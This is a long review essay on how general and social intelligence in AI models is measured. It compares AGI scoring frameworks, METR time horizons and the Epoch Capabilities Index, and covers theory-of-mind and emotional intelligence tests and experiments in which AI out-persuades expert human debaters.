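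GPT-5's score of 57 is the percentage of a checklist that it completed. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 is better than 57 per cent of people or 57 per cent as intelligent as an adult, and the paper doesn't compare the score with those of a human sample. A score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, a much higher standard than having a college degree. Many educated adults would presumably lose some points, for example in calculus or musical judgement.

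The score for each ability is also capped. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, and a model that proved theorems no person could prove would still get 10. So the score can measure progress towards AGI but not how far a machine has gone beyond it.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to its equal weighting of abilities. A system that scores 90 per cent in speed and zero in long-term memory storage gets 9 points from the two, the same as one that scores 90 per cent in knowledge and zero in speed. Reynolds thinks a system that can't retain anything new lacks part of what constitutes general intelligence, whereas a slow one does not.

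The human evidence on whether intelligence requires long-term memory is mixed. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, yet his IQ remained at least average. Intelligence as the tests measure it can therefore survive such a loss. But Molaison could not live independently, which supports the weaker claim that poor memory makes a system much less useful than its total score suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this claim. They say that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total.

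Another of Fourati's arguments for penalising uneven profiles is that the resulting scores are closer to the models' results on other difficult tests. His stricter method gives GPT-5 a score of 24, while the ordinary average gives 58. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles, one version of GPT-5 got about 18 per cent and another got 10. The stricter method gives GPT-4 a score of 7, close to the model's 6 per cent on a difficult set of reasoning problems. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and a test on which GPT-5 got 58 per cent would have supported the ordinary average equally well.

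*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of several definitions of AGI, finds a strength in this one. Its list of abilities comes from earlier research on people, so a developer can't drop the abilities its model lacks and declare success on the rest. But the audit distinguishes CHC theory from the choices Hendrycks and colleagues made later, when they adapted the tests to machines and set the weights. A century of research on human test scores supports grouping vocabulary with general knowledge, but not giving hearing exactly as much weight as reasoning.

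### How much social ability counts

Theory of mind is the only test in Hendrycks and colleagues' score that is specifically about other minds, and it counts for 2 points out of 100. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know this. GPT-5 got both points.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that interpersonal skills are spread across the list. They count empathy as part of common sense, which is worth 2 points, and recognising emotions in faces as part of describing images, which is in a group of visual tasks worth 4. Even if all these points counted as social, they would total only 6, and most of them are for non-social abilities, such as knowing that a dropped bottle breaks. None of the tests requires the model to influence what another person does.

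DeepMind's framework gives social ability a larger role. One of its ten faculties is social cognition, which includes perceiving social cues, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Social cognition would count for 10 per cent if the faculties were averaged. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, theory of mind counts for 2 per cent, so a machine that was perfect in everything else would score 98. DeepMind's framework reports each faculty separately instead of averaging them, so the profile of a machine at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 5th in social cognition would show an obvious deficit.

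For now, this advantage is mostly theoretical. The larger framework emphasizes an ability that its designers say lacks good tests, while the smaller one has a test that GPT-5 has passed.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete rather than using a list of abilities. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

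METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. So a model with a one-hour horizon can't reliably do an hour's work. If we insisted on 80 per cent reliability, its horizon would be only 15 minutes.

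METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and finds that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, and in May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, because when a model completes nearly all of them, many different horizons fit the results about equally well. METR did not consider the figures it published in June robust either.

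Unlike an IQ score, a time horizon has a true zero and equal steps, so one model's horizon can be twice another's. But this doesn't make the model twice as intelligent, just as climbing a mountain twice as high doesn't make a climber twice as fit. The horizon also doesn't show whether a model is ahead of people, because it uses the time people take only to measure the length of tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, but most people couldn't do those tasks, and the model may finish the ones it can do much faster than the skilled person would.

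METR's tasks include almost no dealings with other people. Its method suits tasks that someone can do alone at a computer and whose results a tester can check. The time a task takes is also a doubtful measure of difficulty in social life. Telling a woman that her husband has died takes a few minutes and is much harder than chatting with her for an afternoon.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, one at 160 about 73 and one at 170 about 88. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores.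 This lets it compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

GPT-4 scores 126.2 on this scale, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September. Small differences mean little because the scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but its uncertainty interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

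The index's zero and unit are conventions. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so we can't meaningfully say that Fable 5 is 29 per cent more capable than GPT-4. The index also doesn't show the human level, because it ranks only models. To place a person on it, we would have to give her many of the benchmarks, and if she were an expert in law but hopeless at programming, a single value of C would not fit her scores very well.

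A single score can summarize a model's ability because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Krakauer thinks this may become less true as models increasingly use tools for parts of their reasoning. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores 18 models on several dimensions of teamwork and finds that models with similar overall scores can already differ greatly on individual dimensions.

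ECI draws mostly on tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. Epoch AI could add tests of social skill, but the more social skill differs from the abilities ECI already measures, the less those tests would count. If scores on a benchmark correlate weakly with scores on the others, its best-fitting slope is close to zero, so it barely affects any model's estimated capability.

### Which people are the standard?

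The three measures that refer to people use different comparison groups. DeepMind calls for a representative sample of adults, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a well-educated person who has mastered the whole list, and METR times skilled professionals. The choice of group can reverse a result. Suppose a machine drafts contracts better than 60 per cent of adults. If practising lawyers are on average 1.5 standard deviations better than adults in general, and their skill varies as much, the machine beats only about 11 per cent of them.

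METR's time horizon depends directly on which people are timed. People new to a piece of software may need four hours for a repair that its regular maintainer could do in one. If that ratio held across tasks, timing maintainers instead would divide every model's horizon by four, although the models would perform the same as before.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence refers to the best human brains in every field, but none of these baselines includes them. A representative sample of 1,000 adults contains about ten people from the top 1 per cent in any given ability and almost certainly nobody who is among the best in the world. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine at the top of their sample would need further scrutiny. We could at least test the champions in chess or mathematics, but it is much less clear who is the best in the world at friendship or mediation.

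### Did the machine see the questions?

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes inflate their test scores by training on this material.

Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions and giving both the old and new sets to models and people. If people score 75 per cent on both sets, the sets are equally hard for them. If a model scores 85 per cent on the old set and 70 per cent on the new one, it is ten points ahead of people on the first and five points behind on the second. Unfamiliar formatting or something else could explain some of the drop, but the model's lead on the old questions is no longer good evidence of ability.

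The two frameworks deal with this problem in nearly opposite ways. DeepMind wants to keep its tasks secret. Hendrycks and colleagues publish theirs but describe kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect testers to rephrase questions and look for new ones. Secret tasks give everybody the same test, but outsiders can't judge whether the questions are good, so DeepMind calls for an independent check. Open descriptions let anyone run the test, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two testers may give the same model different scores.

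### The model or the whole system?

People rarely use a model without a harness, which may include a search engine or a file for notes. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and a test of the model alone would not show how the product performs. They acknowledge the drawback that the same model becomes more intelligent when its harness improves, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

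Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories may instead keep the whole conversation in its context window, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up. They argue that these workarounds are inefficient, fail on tasks that take days or weeks, and make a system look more general than it is.

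Under DeepMind's framework, a model that writes notes to a file and rereads them every morning would get credit for memory if it kept track of things well enough. A strict grader using the other framework could call the notes a contortion and give the model no points for storing memories, while a lenient one could give it up to 10. DeepMind's approach seems better for predicting what a machine will do in the world, since a rival or an employer deals with the machine and its notes together. The stricter approach is better for finding out what the model itself has learned and for guessing how it will do without the notes.

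GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points depending on which of two harnesses it used. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers have no access to the harness behind the higher score, so that score can't be used to compare companies fairly.

Burnell and colleagues propose that when machines are compared with people, the people should at least get the same tools. This is a sensible minimum, but if both sides can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what either remembers. The same tool can also help one side much more. A model can read a hundred search results in the time a person needs for one, so the time limit affects the result as much as the tools do. A model can also reread its notes before every sentence of a negotiation, while a person who did that would annoy the other negotiator.

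### Whose values are in the definition?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that choices like these are partly political and ethical, although writers on AGI often present them as technical. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, because calling a behaviour intelligent both describes it and says that it is good in some way. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having.

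Some writers make this decision openly. OpenAI's charter, for example, puts paid work first with the phrase "economically valuable work". The choice is easier to miss in *Levels of AGI*, an earlier DeepMind proposal from 2023, which left out physical tasks without explaining why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast it with a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee.

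They object to hiding the value choices in a definition, not to the values themselves, because large companies then end up making those choices for everyone. They would like more people to have a say. The newer frameworks make some of their choices more explicit. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They also say that their examples are specific to English and that other weights could be reasonable.

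DeepMind's list of social skills includes deception and persuasion, with a note that people could consider either harmful. If a machine refuses to lie during a test of deception, the testers could give it a low score for social skill or praise it for honesty. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which helps in principle, but in practice testers would have to get the machine to deceive someone before they could tell whether it is unable or unwilling to do so.

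The usual answer is that a practical measure need not wait for a final theory of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this approach deflationary. Researchers adopt a standard to compare systems consistently, without claiming that it captures what intelligence really is. Burnell and colleagues take this approach, saying that they did not try to create the definitive account of cognition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that such projects rarely stay neutral. *Levels of AGI*, for example, began as a search for a common language, but it also argued that tests should include things people value beyond money, even if these are harder to measure.

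That reply is correct, but it doesn't make the measures useless. A consumer price index also depends on a judgement about which goods to include, but statisticians publish the basket and the weights, so a pensioner who spends more than most people on heating can work out her own rate of inflation. Similarly, if an AI profile gives a separate score for each ability, a reader who cares more about negotiation than arithmetic can reweight the scores. Reweighting won't help with social cognition, though, until there are good tests to provide a score for it.

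## What do tests of social understanding show about people and machines?

DeepMind's list of mental faculties includes social cognition, but its designers say good tests for it are lacking. Psychologists have been trying to write such tests for about a century. The problems they have had in testing people help explain why machines' high scores are hard to interpret.

### Social intelligence in people

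In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage other people, whether adults or children, and "to act wisely in human relations". As Liu, Rabbani and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Social Gaze of LLMs*, this definition covers both understanding people and acting effectively with them. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other, such as a man who sees why a colleague is hurt but doesn't know what to say to her.

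Understanding is easier to test because a tester can put a question on paper and mark the answer. The George Washington University Social Intelligence Test did this in 1928, with questions on topics such as social situations, a speaker's state of mind and jokes. In 1937 Robert Thorndike (Edward's son) and Saul Stein concluded that the test relied so heavily on skill with words that differences in social intelligence hardly showed. The psychologist J. P. Guilford later argued that understanding behaviour is a separate ability, but psychologists have struggled to build a written test that clearly distinguishes it from verbal ability.

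This old problem is much worse with a language model. Suppose a test score is 70 per cent verbal ability and 30 per cent social ability, each measured in standard deviations from the human average. A model that is 3 standard deviations above average in verbal ability and 1 below in social ability scores 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, while the average person scores 0. A tester who treated the score as a measure of social ability would call the model socially gifted.

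### Who decides what the right answer is?

Somebody has to decide the right answer to a question about how someone feels or what to say to him, whereas the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on who marks it. Tests of emotional intelligence (skill at recognising, understanding and managing emotions) base the right answer on the opinion of a large sample of people, the judgement of experts, or a theory of emotion.

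Under a consensus key, an answer's score is the share of the sample that chose it. Suppose 60 per cent of the sample think a woman in a photograph is sad, 30 per cent think she is angry and 10 per cent think she is afraid. "Sad" then earns 0.6 points, "angry" 0.3 and "afraid" 0.1. If every item has the same split, members of the sample average 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 points per item, and someone who always gives the most popular answer gets 0.60, the maximum.

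Now suppose the majority is wrong on one item in five, and the least popular answer is right. A perfect judge of emotions gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, which is less than a machine would get by always siding with the majority. Language models should be fairly good at that, because they learn by predicting what people write. A consensus key can show that a machine agrees with the public more closely than any person does, but not that it understands emotions better, because every correct answer that most people miss lowers the score.

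Experts may know better than the public, but an answer key set by experts has the same kind of limit, since full marks mean complete agreement with the panel or, if the key comes from a theory, answering as the theory predicts. To detect skill beyond the key, testers would need facts that don't depend on onlookers' opinions, such as what the woman in the photograph said she was feeling, or whether a piece of advice ended a quarrel.

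The scoring also complicates the dispute over whether emotional intelligence belongs in CHC theory, the standard classification of human abilities. Carolyn MacCann and colleagues argued in 2014 that it does. They gave college students tests of emotional intelligence and various ordinary mental tests, and found that the emotional tests correlated with the others but also formed their own cluster, as a broad ability should. However, the emotional tests all came from one battery, and tests with the same format and the same kind of scoring key can form a cluster for that reason alone. Under a consensus key, for example, people with conventional opinions would tend to do well on all of them. Naming a character's emotion also takes vocabulary, which CHC theory already counts under another broad ability.

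If MacCann and colleagues are right, the AGI score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out an eleventh broad ability, emotional intelligence. Given the same weight as the other ten, it would make up about 9 per cent of the total, compared with 2 per cent for theory of mind now.

### Stories about false beliefs

Most research on theory of mind in machines has used stories about a character who believes something false, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers. In one such story, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam can't see inside, so she reads the label and expects chocolate. To work this out, you have to set aside what you know about the bag and consider only what she knows. Children usually become able to do this between the ages of four and six.

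The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like this to language models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites his early result that a version of GPT-3.5 answered 93 per cent correctly, about as well as nine-year-olds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, for the study he published in 2024, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks so that models could not have memorised them. Kosinski tested 11 models, and the best, GPT-4, solved 75 per cent of them, about as many as six-year-olds.

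Kosinski had made the marking stricter, so GPT-4's lower score doesn't mean that it was worse than GPT-3.5. Each task now came in eight versions, including some in which the character's belief is true, and a model had to get all eight right. If its errors were independent, a model that got 96.5 per cent of the versions right would solve only 75 per cent of the tasks.

Kosinski argued that either language models had acquired theory of mind as a by-product of learning to predict text, or the tests psychologists had used on children for decades don't measure theory of mind.

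Ullman (2023), a psychologist at Harvard, replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that the models didn't really pass the tests. He made Sam's bag transparent, so she can see the popcorn and the "chocolate" label shouldn't fool her. When GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent. It also chose chocolate when Sam couldn't read, when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and when she had put the popcorn in the bag herself.

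The model's answers were also inconsistent, and could change with the spacing of the text. When the sentence was about what Sam loves eating, the model favoured popcorn over chocolate for the transparent bag, by 58 per cent to 36. Ullman had first reported that it favoured chocolate here too, and he traced the difference to an extra space he had typed before one of the sentences.

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box, then leaves too. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself. The model seems to have learned that people in these stories look in the wrong place.

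Ullman thinks a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, we suspect that it has memorised the small ones rather than learned to multiply. This argument is persuasive when the failure reveals what the program is doing, as in the story about Mark. It is less persuasive for the transparent bag, because a model could fail there without misunderstanding beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed that story step by step in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

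Ullman also assumed that people would find his alterations trivial. To test this, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave altered stories to 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, and people failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models did poorly too. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) accept that people do worse on the altered stories but add that the models did significantly worse than people. So Ullman was right that the models were less reliable than people, but failing an altered story can't by itself show that someone lacks theory of mind, unless many adults lack it too.

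### The comparison with 1,907 people

The altered stories were a side experiment in a larger comparison by Strachan and colleagues, who tested 1,907 people altogether. About 50 people took each test in the main battery, and each model took each test in 15 separate sessions. The researchers wrote new items for the tests that were already public. The table compares three models' results with people's.

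| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Same | Same | Same |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | Same | Worse |
| Explaining odd behaviour in stories | Better | Same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

The last row is surprising because LLaMA2-70B was otherwise the weakest of the three. In one faux pas story, Lisa visits her friend Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and says that the curtains are horrible. Test-takers are asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is no. When GPT-4 missed a question of this kind, it had nearly always answered that the story didn't give enough information, which is literally true. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right.

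LLaMA2-70B's success had a simpler explanation. The right answer to the key question is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always assumes ignorance gets full marks. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, with a remark suggesting that the speaker knew, that she didn't, or neither. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to match the version. LLaMA2-70B didn't distinguish the stories that implied knowledge from the neutral ones.

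The best model scored lower than people on the original test because it was cautious, and the worst model scored higher because it had a bias that happened to match the correct answers. Strachan and colleagues could identify these causes only because they wrote versions of the same story with different correct answers, a control that most benchmarks lack.

All these models are now old. In *ToMBench* (2024), a broader set of tasks, people scored 86.1 per cent and GPT-4 scored 75.3, although GPT-4 did better than people on false beliefs. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 beat people at sixth-order inferences, such as "Anna thinks that Ben hopes that Carl believes..." and so on through six minds. GPT-5 later got full marks for theory of mind in the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues. Even the weakest model that Strachan and colleagues tested in 2023 matched people on standard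 false-belief stories, so we can't learn much about the models of 2026 from those stories.

### Emotional intelligence on paper

Tests of emotional intelligence are better at distinguishing between high scorers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. None of the five uses a consensus key. The last column gives the score expected from guessing.

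| The test-taker has to choose | Key | People compared | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action for someone in a bad situation | Experts | 112 students | 25% |
| The emotion someone probably feels, or its cause | Theory of emotion | 200 students | 20% |
| Two emotions that fit a longer story | Theory and data on signs of emotion | 180 online workers | 20% |
| The two most helpful thoughts when upset at work | Theory of helpful strategies | Students and university staff | 50% |
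| The best response to another person's emotion at work | Theory of conflict management | Students and university staff | 20% |

In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels from options that include relief, regret and sadness. In the last test, which is harder, a friendly colleague tells you in tears that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options range from cancelling the meeting and having coffee with him to promising to talk another day.

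Across the five tests, the models averaged 81 per cent and the people 56. Guessing would average 27 per cent, so the people covered about 40 per cent of the distance from guessing to full marks, and the models about 74 per cent. The people were mostly students, so the models were being compared with fairly ordinary human ability.

All the questions for at least three of the tests are online, so the models may have been trained on some of them. But Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, with answers, and gave the old and new versions to 467 people. The two sets were equally difficult. A model probably couldn't write workable new questions from memorized answers alone.

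People's scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46. Schlegel and colleagues call this strong, but it is only about as high as the correlation between two ordinary mental tests on different subjects. Two versions of the same test should correlate more highly than that, unless both contain a lot of random error. So although the new questions were as hard as the old ones, they may not have measured quite the same thing.

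### Advice for difficult colleagues

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of published answers by using a teamwork test whose key was not publicly available. The test describes 12 difficult situations with four possible actions each, and the test-taker picks the best and the worst. A choice that matches the verdict of 109 experts earns a point, and choosing the opposite (such as picking the worst action as the best) loses one, so scores run from −24 to 24.

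The human comparison group consisted of 276 people applying to become pilots. They were well educated and had every reason to try hard.

| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| You.com's assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Google Gemini | 13.9 |

The applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 3.27, so Claude scored about 1.6 standard deviations above their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, Claude did better than roughly 94 per cent of the applicants. That is a very good result for a 2024 model, but it doesn't come close to showing that Claude is better than the best people.

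The averages also hide some odd failures. In the ninth situation, 59 per cent of the applicants found the best action. None of the five chatbots did, though each took the test ten times. Gemini and You.com's assistant sometimes called the same action the best in one run and the worst in another. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel normally gets one answer, so she can't tell whether another attempt would have produced the opposite.

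Mittelstädt and colleagues note that agreeing with Western experts may simply mean having Western standards. Telling the boss in front of everyone that he is wrong is considered honest in some workplaces and insulting in others. If experts elsewhere wrote the answer key, the applicants and the chatbots could both lose points, though not necessarily the same number.

### Do we judge people on the same evidence?

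Defenders of the machines can argue that we credit people with social understanding because of what they say and do. Nobody examines a child's brain before accepting that she understands Sam's mistake about the popcorn. If a model gives the same answers to the same questions, it seems unfair to demand more evidence.

Ullman replies that we know more about the child than her answers. She has a brain like ours and has encountered only a tiny fraction of the text that a language model learns from. A test can therefore be valid for children but invalid for models, which is called a failure of measurement invariance. This means we can reject both sides of Kosinski's dilemma. As a comparison, Ullman points out that it would be rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but not a recording that does so when a sensor detects us.

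Hu and colleagues clarify the disagreement by separating the claim that a model gives the same answers as people from the claim that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Children who touch a dot on their own forehead after looking in a mirror show that they recognise themselves. Hu and colleagues describe an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot makes the same movement without recognising itself, but the test is still valid for children.

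A model's abilities can be compared with ours even if it uses a different computation, but its method has to work in situations outside the test, and the robot's method doesn't.

Defenders tend to overlook that we know more about what these test scores mean for people than for models. Over decades of research, psychologists have found that people's scores on tests like the one for teamwork predict how well they do their jobs and work in groups. Mittelstädt and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether chatbots with higher scores also treat people better elsewhere. Researchers could collect the same kind of evidence for models by checking whether those with the best scores also give users the best help.

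Better-designed stories would help too. Hu and colleagues warn that a model may answer correctly for a bad reason. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks belong there. Testers can catch this by also telling the story with the rooms swapped. A company may also add published failures to a model's training data, which fixes those questions without improving the model's method.

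A model can also get an answer wrong for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. If the story includes the detail that Sam can't taste or smell what is in the bag, a careful reader may wonder why it is there and conclude that she must be relying on the label. Children who watch the scene acted out with puppets don't get this misleading hint.

Researchers have also studied how much of people's theory of mind could come from exposure to language. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes an experiment that used GPT-3's word probabilities to predict people's answers to false-belief stories. If the probabilities had fully explained the answers, exposure to language might have been enough to produce the ability. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 struggled to match or explain people's answers. This suggests that people use something besides patterns in language,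 although a stronger model might explain more.

### Predicting and acting

The most serious objection to written tests, which goes back to the second half of Thorndike's definition, is that a model may predict what people think without being able to use the prediction. The 2024 benchmark SimpleToM tests for this gap with short stories. In one, Mary takes a can of mouldy crisps to the cashier, and the model is asked whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps, and whether paying would be reasonable. Models did well on the first question and much worse on the other two. Riemer and colleagues similarly found that models could often predict what a partner would do but struggled to adapt to it, even when the partner behaved very simply.

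*Doing Things with Words* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini often failed to choose suitable actions in simulated everyday situations. But this was a small model, and choosing an action from a description is still a written test. A test of whether a player can act on its understanding of someone has to let that person respond.

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game that does this. A persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. The target is a simple program that always picks the proposal it rates highest given the facts it has. The persuader knows all the facts and can reveal some of them but cannot lie.

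In a simplified game about AI policy, the target values slower development and more public trust at 1 point each, and faster development at −1. At first the target knows only that option C would increase trust. It doesn't know that C would also speed up development, that A would slow it, or that B would slow it and increase trust.

| Facts the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
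| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development, C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Of the 16 ways to choose which of the four facts to reveal, only the one in the middle row makes A the clear winner, so a persuader who reveals too little or too much will lose.

In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. In the other half, this information was hidden and the persuader had to ask for it. The target answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information.

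When the information was visible, OpenAI's model o1-preview won 78 per cent of the time and people won 22 per cent. When it was hidden, people won 29 per cent, and o1-preview did not do significantly better than the 10 per cent that the researchers allowed for luck. (The paper puts the model 11 points behind people, but it also says that the model gained 68 points when the information was visible. These figures imply hidden scores of 18 and 10 per cent, so they can't both be exact.)

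This shows whether the model failed to find out what the target knew and wanted or failed to use that information, which written tests don't distinguish. Once it had the information, o1-preview could usually pick the right facts, so its problem was getting it. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40 per cent of games, while no model did so in more than 23 per cent. The models may be able to ask but not be in the habit of doing so. If one line of instructions were enough to make a model ask, the gap would be weak evidence about its understanding.

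The people's results are harder to interpret. Seeing the information didn't help them, which suggests that reading the target's mind wasn't the difficult part. Some people never won in five attempts, while others won every time. The game apparently tests skill at logic puzzles as well as social skill, so many tactful people would do badly at it.

The newer model o3 showed the same pattern in a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). It did very well when it was shown what the target knew and wanted, and no better than chance when that information was hidden, while people did moderately well in both cases. When the researchers replaced the program with human targets, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, and the difference was significant when the information was visible.

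Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without working out what is on their minds, for example by using rhetoric. Their experiments are good evidence that o3 doesn't reliably seek out what it needs to know about someone. They also show the limits of using the program as a stand-in for a person. The program responds only to relevant facts, while real people also respond to confidence, flattery and a well-told story, so a model that fails to persuade the program may still persuade them.

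## How do machines do when they deal with real people?

In experiments with real people so far, machines do much better at influencing people than at resisting people who try to influence them.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, using 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the extra shift in ratings, in points, compared with this group. Participants didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

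The human side was much stronger than in most comparisons. It included winners of an online persuasion tournament, 56 world championship debaters, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could prepare and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

In the first two experiments, the AI models shifted attitudes by 13.9 points on average. The debaters shifted them by about 6 points less, and the canvassers in the third experiment were also about 6 points behind the AI. No individual persuader did better than the AI. Persuaders with similar experience hardly differed, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points when Hackenburg and colleagues pooled the groups. If that figure holds for debaters, a debater three standard deviations above average would still have been about 4 points behind the AI. Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with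 the best human brains. These experiments come closer to that comparison than the written tests do, though experienced salespeople or politicians might have done better.

The researchers then tried to find out why the AI won. They gave some debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. They also slowed some AI models down and shortened their messages so that the models wrote about as much as a debater.

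| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, which means that much of the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in the time available. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This correlation is weaker evidence than the effect of slowing the AI down, because groups that made more claims may also have differed in other ways.

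The human persuaders had to type every message during the conversation, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Debaters normally speak, and in the 95 seconds that one spent on a 54-word message, she could have spoken more than 200 words. In speech the AI would lose most of its lead in speed, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. But a lot of real persuasion happens in writing, where the AI's speed is an advantage that we have to count if we define superintelligence by performance.

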